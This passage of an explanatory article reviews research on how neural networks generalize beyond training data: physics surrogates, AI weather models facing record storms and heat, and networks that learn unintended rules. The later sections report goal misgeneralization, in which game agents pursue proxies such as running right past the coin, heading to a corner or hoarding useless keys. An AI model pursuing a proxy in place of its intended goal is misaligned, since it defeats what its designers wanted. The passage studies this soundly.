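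This may explain other successes too. In *Solution of the Newtonian plane Couette flow with dynamic wall slip* (2026), a DeepONet predicted the flow between two plates with an error of 0.88% to 1.64% for the driving signal sin(4πt), which the paper describes as purely out-of-distribution. That signal wasn't in the training data, but it could still lie within the range that the training signals cover.

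### Correcting a surrogate for each new case

When the built-in structure isn't enough, users can give the surrogate information about the new case. Zhu and colleagues tested two sources of such information on a diffusion–reaction equation. Their DeepONet had an error of 0.74% on familiar inputs and 10.4% on rougher ones.

The first source was the equation. Training the network further on each new input, to reduce the equation residual for that input alone, cut the error to 0.32%. A PINN trained from scratch on the same problem reached 0.49%, so most of the accuracy came from the equation, and the pretrained network mainly provided a better starting point. Including the equation only in the original training had almost no effect on rough inputs, where the error was still 10.2%. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) had earlier proposed a similar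 correction for each new case.

The second source was a small number of true values of the new solution. The researchers continued training on these together with the original data, so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned. They also fitted a Gaussian process, a standard method for drawing a smooth surface through data points, to the new values alone. The errors were:

| New observations | Gaussian process alone | Corrected DeepONet |
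|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34.5% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The pretrained network helped most when observations were scarce. With 200 observations, fitting a surface to the data without the network would have worked better. *Operator learning for predicting multiscale bubble growth dynamics* (2020), an earlier study, retrained only the last layer of the trunk net on a few new measurements. Zhu and colleagues found that training on new measurements alone was not always stable or accurate.

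The equation was also used to decide when a correction was necessary. The residual of the uncorrected prediction was much larger for rougher inputs than for familiar ones, so a large residual can flag risky cases even when the true solution is unknown. A small residual is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, as the failed PINNs on the convection equation showed.

For the delivery robot, the closest equivalent to a new observation would be feedback from its designers in the new building. That feedback could correct the robot's goal, but only after someone noticed that it needed correcting.

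### Combining learned parts with known physics

Hybrid models use a solver for the known physics and a network for the rest. Suppose a rod conducts heat in the usual way but also loses heat to the air by some unknown process. If a solver handles the conduction, that part stays correct for any new value of α, and only the learned heat loss can be wrong outside the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called NOVA, in which a convolutional network learns a set of patterns from solved examples. For each new problem, NOVA solves for a new last layer that best fits the equation, the boundary conditions and the starting state, much like the method of Négiar, Mahoney and Krishnapriyan. This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution, so it needs no further training or new data.

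Wei and colleagues trained NOVA on chemical reactions that started from random noise and tested it on reactions that started from geometric patterns. Its average error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of an FNO and a U-Net rose by orders of magnitude. They also trained NOVA on fluid channels with one to three inlets, and it still gave accurate predictions for four, where a U-Net's output was meaningless. The comparison is uneven because NOVA used the equation for every new problem, while the purely data-driven networks had no access to it. The results therefore show the value of having the equation more than an ability to extrapolate from examples.

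They also reveal a problem with choosing models by training error. The researchers searched 200 network designs, and those that worked best after the physics step did not have the lowest training loss. The design with the lowest loss did significantly worse, even on problems from the training distribution. The patterns that best reproduce the training solutions aren't necessarily the most useful for building new solutions.

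*Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (Serrano, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting a new system without knowing its equation. The method trains a model on systems with only one process each, such as pure diffusion or pure transport by a current, and stores a separate learned operator for each training example. Given 16 snapshots of a new system, it searches for the combination of stored operators that best reproduces the snapshots. It then predicts the future by applying these operators in turn at every step, a standard technique called operator splitting.

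The heat equation shows why splitting can reach beyond the training range. Diffusion with a coefficient of 2.5 has exactly the same effect as diffusion with coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.5 applied in turn, each over the same time step. All three are within the training range, which ended at 1. In tests with coefficients from 1 to 3, splitting reduced the underlying model's error from 15.9% to 0.2%. For faster currents, it reduced the error from 76.8% to 5.2%.

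The method was also the most accurate on six of seven systems that combined processes the model had been trained on only separately. For a viscous fluid, which combines frictionless flow and diffusion, its error was 6.6%, compared with 19.8% for the best competing method. On the seventh system, nonlinear transport with diffusion, its error was 5.6%, compared with 3.1% for a plain FNO.

Like a Hamiltonian network, splitting relies on a built-in assumption, in this case that the equation is a sum of separate terms. It works because many physical equations have this form. It can fail if the new system contains a process that no combination of stored operators can reproduce. The user might notice this from a poor fit to the 16 snapshots, but not if the process only becomes important later.

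## What happens when AI weather models meet storms and records they have not seen?

AI weather models are neural surrogates for the whole atmosphere. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and they make longer forecasts by rollout. Physics-based models solve equations of motion that apply to storms of any strength. An AI model learns from only a few decades of weather, so a storm stronger than any in those decades tests whether it can extrapolate.

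### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Nobody can order a storm of unprecedented strength, but researchers can make ordinary strong storms unprecedented for a model by deleting them from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model built on a variant of the FNO. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm. They then prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

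- all the data
- the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removes roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- a set of the same size that keeps the strong cyclones and omits other moments at random
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

The researchers trained five copies of the model on each set, starting from different random weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. In ERA5, each storm stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

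One of them was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h within a day in 2023. Models trained on all the data, or on the randomly reduced set, forecast this about a day late, but nearly all of their forecasts had Lee's pressure dropping below 970 hPa. Models that had never trained on a strong cyclone forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

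The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, these models strengthened the storm for about a day, and then it nearly stopped strengthening, close to the limit of their training data. When the forecast started a day after the crossing, the strong storm was already in the input, and the models weakened it. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because they were becoming numerically unstable.

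Ordinary tests did not reveal this. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, and they predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well.

The models trained on all the data hadn't learned all of the relevant physics either. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of low pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Neither group's forecasts reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The models that forecast strong storms well were no closer to it than those that failed, so learning this balance doesn't explain the difference between them.

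The experiment covers one model and one kind of storm. It also removed Categories 3 and 4 from the training data along with Category 5, so the model had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms at most. A model trained on Category 4 storms might be able to forecast Category 5.

### Why storms in another ocean helped and mid-latitude storms didn't

Removing only one ocean's strong cyclones from the training data did much less harm. Models that had never trained on a strong western Pacific cyclone still forecast that all the tested storms there would strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. This is a harder test than the North Atlantic one, because the western Pacific accounted for about half of the strong-cyclone data and the North Atlantic only about 9%.

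The models trained without tropical cyclones still had many pressures below 988 hPa in their training data, because winter storms in the middle latitudes often reach them. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and very low pressure in them often occurs with only light wind. A tropical cyclone is instead powered by the heat released when vapour condenses in rising warm, moist air, and its winds are strongest near the centre. A network receives the whole state of the atmosphere, not just the pressure, so training on low pressures in mid-latitude storms may be of little use for predicting tropical cyclones.

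In the delivery robot example, a training building somewhere else with its red door to the south would correspond to a strong cyclone in another ocean. A building with only some other object at its south end would be more like a mid-latitude storm.

### Dubai's rain and the idea of translocation

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, named this transfer between places "translocation", which means learning to forecast an event that is unprecedented in one place from similar events, at least as strong, in other places. They reserve "extrapolation" for learning from weaker events in the same place.

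Their main case is a storm that dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours in April 2024. The most rain in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Both extrapolated far beyond the training data for Dubai, but the training data also contained storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with up to 126 mm.

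To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the researchers capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and trained the model further on the altered data. The forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 mm. GraphCast still predicted the storm's winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed. If it had been extrapolating from Dubai's weaker storms, the cap elsewhere shouldn't have lowered the forecast.

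This test is less clean than the cyclone test because the cap adds false examples as well as withholding real ones. In the false examples, a storm with enough moisture for 90 mm of rain produces only 30 mm, and even a model that could extrapolate might learn that false rule. The result still shows that rainfall in distant storms influences how much rain GraphCast forecasts for Dubai.

GraphCast also underestimated some storms within its training range. The five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023 brought 90 to 100 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. FuXi, another AI model, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to lost fine detail, which they blame on spectral bias and on training for accuracy several days ahead. So underestimating an extreme event doesn't necessarily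 mean that an AI model failed to extrapolate.

They also suggest that translocation may be a form of interpolation. If GraphCast's internal representation of a storm depends little on location, its representation of the Dubai storm may fall among those of many storms in its training data.

### The dispute over records

Local records are common enough to analyze statistically. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. Counting every grid cell and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. They compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model.

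Over all weather in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models implicitly cap their forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

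Two papers from October 2026 dispute this reading: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Both start from what the AI models in the comparison learned to output. These models are deterministic, meaning that they give a single forecast, and developers usually train such models on squared error or a similar loss. When the future is uncertain, squared error again favours the average of the possible outcomes (the conditional mean).

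Suppose everything known on Monday leaves four equally likely temperatures for Thursday: 36, 38, 40 and 42 degrees. The best forecast by squared error is 39 degrees. Suppose that this is also the local record, and that the same situation comes up many times:

| Days included | Average temperature | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 39 | 0 |
| Days above the record (40 or 42) | 41 | −2 |
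| Days more than 2 degrees above it (42) | 42 | −3 |

Even an ideal mean forecast, which is as good as the available information allows and has no cap on its values, appears to underestimate records, and its error grows with the margin by which the record is broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that if the available information stays the same, raising the threshold makes such a forecast's average error more negative or leaves it unchanged. The growing errors are therefore not enough to prove that AI models can't extrapolate.

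Scoring only the record days also rewards exaggeration. Always forecasting 42 degrees gives an average squared error of 14 over all days, compared with 5 for always forecasting 39. On the record days alone, the error is 2 for the 42-degree forecast and 5 for the 39-degree forecast. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Wessel and colleagues add that HRES simulates one possible future, so its forecasts keep the extremes that averaging removes. That can't fully explain its smaller errors, because a random pick from the four temperatures would have an average squared error of 10 on the record days, twice that of the mean. HRES might also lean towards extremes, contain information that the AI forecasts lack, or benefit from the data used as the truth. Or the AI forecasts might fall short of the ideal mean, in which case Zhang and colleagues could still be right.

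### Misses, false alarms and the choice of truth

HRES does lean towards extremes for heat, according to Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. (Zhongwei Zhang, the lead author of the study of records, is one of the authors.) They counted how often the models forecast records in 2022, including Microsoft's AI model Aurora:

| Records and model | Records missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Forecast records per actual record |
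|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat, GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat, Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind, HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind, GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind, Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, HRES generally did best. The AI models did better than HRES at longer forecast lengths on a score that also counts false alarms, but that score is skewed too, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues then separated the information in the forecasts from systematic errors in their values, and found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records. The scores differed mainly because forecast values were too mild or too extreme, which a statistical correction can partly fix.

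Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the forecaster's dilemma. They also compared the models on cases selected because the forecast exceeded the record, whatever happened afterwards, and HRES still did better. But for temperature, the winner can depend on which data serve as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the records that ERA5 showed in 2020 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts in two ways, once against ERA5 and once against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts:

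| Records | HRES error against ERA5 | GraphCast error against ERA5 | HRES error against ECMWF's analysis | GraphCast error against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, each model does better than the other when scored against the data it is tied to, which for GraphCast is ERA5, its training data. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis. They also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's analysis, scoring them all against that analysis, and HRES again did better on records. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on actual records whichever data Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so the AI models' larger errors there are harder to attribute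 to the choice of data.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A probabilistic model produces many possible futures, called an ensemble, so it doesn't have to average them into one forecast. If 12 of 50 futures break the record, the forecast probability is 24%. Researchers can score these probabilities on every day, whether or not a record was broken, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using ERA5 as the truth. Their score counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. In two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. For wind records, three of them scored 16–19% better, but the fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse. The advantage shrank in longer forecasts, to 2–10%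 for heat records at ten days.

In two-day forecasts of heat that exceeded the old record by twice the usual year-to-year variation in monthly maxima, the AI models' advantage rose to 55–62%, but only 28 such cases occurred. On those cases, the forecasts of WeatherNext 2, a Google model, were 18% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 scored better overall because it gave fewer false alarms, whereas the ensemble had given such heat about eight times too much probability. The AI models did better on cold records broken by the same margin. On the 203 cases that occurred, WeatherNext 2 had about half the error of the physics-based ensemble.

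Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, used a finer grid, and checked the forecasts against ECMWF's analysis. Two AI ensembles scored 21% and 24% better than the physics-based one at forecasting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so much of this gap was a correctable bias. The AI ensembles still had better overall scores for heat extremes.

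The physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records in one study and far too many extreme ones in the other. The studies used different grids and different data as the truth, and the second finding concerns only heat well beyond the old record. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth instead, their results were mixed. The AI models again did better, by 7–19%, when compared against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

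These results count against the claim that AI models fail whenever a local record falls, at least for temperature. But they don't show the kind of extrapolation that the cyclone experiment tested. In July 2022, 40°C was a record in London but would have been ordinary in Baghdad, and these models train on data from both cities. They may therefore predict local records by translocation, which means applying what they learned from one region to another.

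Recent results on cyclones have the same limit, since none of the tests removed strong cyclones from the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI system trained on a cyclone database as well as global weather, predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. Of these, the two operational models had a larger advantage over ECMWF's ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

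### How far the published evidence goes

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies. It concludes that AI models mostly do better on cyclone paths and on temperature extremes within the training range. Physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of events, and they still do better on record-breaking events.

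The review's conclusion about records rests on the handful of its 73 studies that address records explicitly, the largest of which is by Zhang and colleagues. Almost all such evaluations test deterministic models trained on squared error. The review also excludes preprints, including the two October papers on probabilistic models. Its conclusion is therefore fair for deterministic models but provides little information about the newer ensembles. For those, the evidence on heat is encouraging but covers a single year, and the evidence on wind is mixed.

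Messori and colleagues cite two experiments on true extrapolation. One is the cyclone experiment, and the other is an earlier study by Scher and Messori (2019) of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. A network trained on all of the system's typical states reproduced it almost perfectly, but it did very poorly on any part the researchers left out of training.

The review also describes a case in which an AI forecast may have been right for the wrong reason. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the U.S. High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, operational physics-based models moved the front too slowly. AI models predicted its timing better but missed the sharpness of the temperature drop. The researchers who studied the event speculate that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move.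 If so, they would do worse on a front that moved slowly.

### Weather in a warmer climate

An AI climate emulator is a surrogate that simulates years or decades of weather instead of a few days. Part of its appeal is that long runs take little compute, so a researcher could estimate how often a once-in-500-years storm strikes by simulating 10,000 years and counting. Sun and colleagues doubt that this would work, given the cyclone results, though they describe the concern as speculative until someone tests it. If an emulator can't produce storms stronger than those in its training data, a longer run only repeats the range of storms in that data, and the few decades of real weather used for training still limit the estimate.

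Warming also moves ordinary weather towards the edge of the training range. This may affect short forecasts less than long simulations, since each forecast starts from a measured state of the current climate. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Rackow and colleagues that AI models' short-term skill is fairly robust under climate change.

Translocation could help an emulator with some of the warming, because a future summer in Paris may resemble a present one in Seville. It can't help in the same way in the hottest places on Earth, where a warmer summer would have no precedent anywhere in the data. Developers could train the emulator on physics-based simulations of warmer climates, which Messori and colleagues list among several approaches that researchers have barely tested for unprecedented events. The physics-based model would then do the extrapolation, and the emulator would reproduce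 its errors.

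## When several rules fit the training data, which one does a network learn?

It is hard to tell what an AI weather model learned from the weather record, because nobody designed the record to test a particular rule. In smaller experiments, researchers can choose two rules, train a network on data where both give the same answers, and then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. They have done this for physical prediction, where the rules are laws of motion, and for goals, where the rules are outcomes to pursue. In both areas, networks often learned something other than the intended rule, though a modest amount of well-chosen training data could change that.

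### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a single planet circling a star, both accounts predict the same path, but only Newton's gives the force.

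In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's account. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). When it predicted positions a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

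The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, and three of them, including cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), didn't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

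The five formulas are better evidence that the transformer had no law of gravity than that it had five different laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from the same trained network, and symbolic regression would also return unrelated formulas if the network's predictions followed no short formula.

The comparison with the simple model is also uneven, because the simple model received the planet's mass. The transformer couldn't work it out from the positions, since a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. To reduce this problem, the researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose motions reveal their masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still not Newton's law.

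In a more general test that didn't involve forces, the researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network represented orbits by those quantities, it should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

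Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks learn mainly what their training task requires. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still gave the right set of legal next moves, the only thing its original training had required. Such networks may also learn other things about the board. With further training, a transformer already trained on Othello moves identified which colour had more tiles with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

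*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up the orbit result and argues that a transformer's inductive biases guide which account of the orbits it learns. An experiment that Vafa and colleagues cite fits this view. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a graph neural network and used it to recover his law of gravity from orbital data.

### Copying the nearest training case

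*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained video generators on simulated balls. In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen. The network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest. The correct rule is that the ball keeps its speed (the law of inertia).

The training balls had speeds from 1 to 4. On new balls within the training range, a network trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. On balls with speeds or sizes outside the range, its error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized network was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a model already trained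 on ordinary videos, and its error outside the range was 18 times its error inside.

When the training speeds had a gap, the networks tended to copy the nearest cases they had seen. A network trained only on speeds of 1–1.25 and 3.75–4 made balls of intermediate speed drift towards one of those ranges. With a narrower gap, it got most intermediate speeds right. In a task with two colliding balls, the networks also handled unseen combinations of speeds that were surrounded by training combinations, but failed on combinations outside that region, the convex hull of the training data. The hull separated success from failure here because only two speeds mattered, but it is of little use for images with thousands of pixels.

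In another test, the training balls were all fast (2.5 to 4) and the test balls were slower. When every training ball moved to the right, the network tended to speed up the slow ones. When the training set also included mirrored videos, so that balls moved both ways, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the three frames the network was given. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had matched it to a mirrored training video. The network can't have matched on velocity alone, since a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. But a slow ball barely moves in three frames, so its direction may have been a weak cue.

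These networks were small, but *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art video models, which are larger, frequently break physical laws. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that these models capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects usually falling, without enforcing the laws.

### A coin, a corner and too many keys

The best-known experiments on goals are older and used small networks that played simple video games. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which ignored the coin, played CoinRun, a game in which the character runs from left to right past obstacles. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same rewards.

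Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often the agent reached a randomly placed coin. It got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. An untrained policy that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent therefore probably picked up most of its coins in passing, and the 3.6-percentage-point difference could come from its skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

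The rule "reach the end wall" also fits the training data. Langosco and colleagues separated it from "run to the right" by letting the agent pass through the wall, and the agent ran through and kept going all 114 times. The agent had a second component, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the two components had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

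In a maze game, an agent earned a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as if they were the goal, rather than a means to the reward.

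### Colour against shape

Researchers have tested whether video models and game agents favour colour or shape. Kang and colleagues trained a video model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so a blue ball turned into a blue square. Similar tests of other pairs of attributes showed that the model was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape. The order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the component that compresses the images. Some of the preferences were slight, though, and the model could usually preserve both size and velocity when the combination was unfamiliar.

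Langosco and colleagues found an apparently similar preference in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test and a different explanation for the preference. The agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents, with about 100 or more random seeds for each version of the task. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

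The explanation lies in how the image reaches the network. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the network receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | absent |
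| Green line | absent | visible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and both methods work perfectly in training. An agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green, the same agent sees two objects that differ only in shape, and it may well choose the line. Whether an agent seems to choose by colour or by shape therefore depends partly on which grid it uses.

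The choice of grid varied with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, about half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured the yellow gem over the red line. In the 750-model test of neural operators, models of the same design also responded very differently to the same shift.

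This explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible only in the red grid, then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. About half the agents pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both objects are equally bright in the red grid, so the choice of grid doesn't explain an individual agent's preference.

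Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Someone who tested a few dozen agents would probably have missed this behaviour. Training a frontier AI model hundreds of times to look for such exceptions isn't practical. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold after retraining with a new random seed.

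### How much varied data it takes

Networks cope better with new combinations of familiar things than with speeds outside the training range. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which a red ball and four other types of object fall and collide. Choosing four types from eight gives 70 combinations, and the researchers kept ten for testing. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible:

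| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos for 24% of the new combinations, so the size of the network mattered too. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations more than the number of videos, but the two increased together, so the experiment doesn't separate them. Recent video models still have difficulty combining physical laws. The benchmark *Apple-π* (2026) found that they generally did worse when several laws applied in sequence than when only one did, because each stage has to start from the result of the previous one.

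The coin experiment needed much less variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent was far more likely to pursue it in the test, and more randomization helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward in training. If running right still reaches a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, the loss is only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the available reward.

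In the maze, exceptions to the proxy were less effective. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, so heading for the corner no longer matched the rewards exactly. The agent still relied on the location until the region was quite large. A network can keep a rule that its training data contradict if the rule is nearly right. A few training buildings with the red door to the south might correct the delivery robot, but designers couldn't count on it.

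Armstrong and colleagues used human feedback instead. Their algorithm used data from 50 levels with moved coins, but no rewards from them, to produce two possible goals that matched "get the coin" and "run to the right". An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of levels. After a person chose the right goal from two pictures and the agent trained on it, the figure rose to 71.7%. This single choice was enough to identify the intended goal, but the algorithm first needed data from the new kind of level.

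### Why one rule wins

One of several proposed reasons why a network learns one fitting rule and not another is availability, meaning that some features take up more of the input or need less processing to detect. On the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues point out that changing a ball's colour alters nearly all its pixels, whereas turning it into a square mainly alters the corners. If this is why the model keeps an object's colour over its shape, colour should lose its advantage when a change of shape also alters many pixels. When they tested this with balls and rings, the model no longer always kept the colour. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

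Availability explains less about the maze agents. On a black background, the yellow line is equally bright in the red and green grids, but individual agents came to rely more on one grid than the other. When two features are about equally available, the random seed can determine which one an agent learns to use.

Another proposed reason is simplicity. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. For example, running right is simpler than finding a coin, and an agent collects keys before it can open chests. But these explanations came after the results, and almost any learned rule can look simple in hindsight.

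Physics is a harder test, because the correct law is often simple by any ordinary standard. The law of inertia requires only that the speed stays the same, and Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, yet the networks learned neither. If simplicity explains what they did learn, "simple" must mean easy for the particular network to represent. The explanation can predict what a network will learn only if someone measures this before the experiment.

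A related idea is that a network may learn one rule quickly, as it does with low frequencies, and then make too few errors for training to push it towards another. This could explain why the maze agent kept heading for the corner after the cheese began to move around. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that much longer training made agents slightly more likely to learn the intended goal in one maze where a small share of levels contradicted the proxy. When no training example separates the rules, following the wrong one causes no errors for longer training to correct. Kang and colleagues' video models performed about the same after 300,000 training steps as after 100,000. However, none of these experiments set out to measure which rule a network learned first, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

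### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

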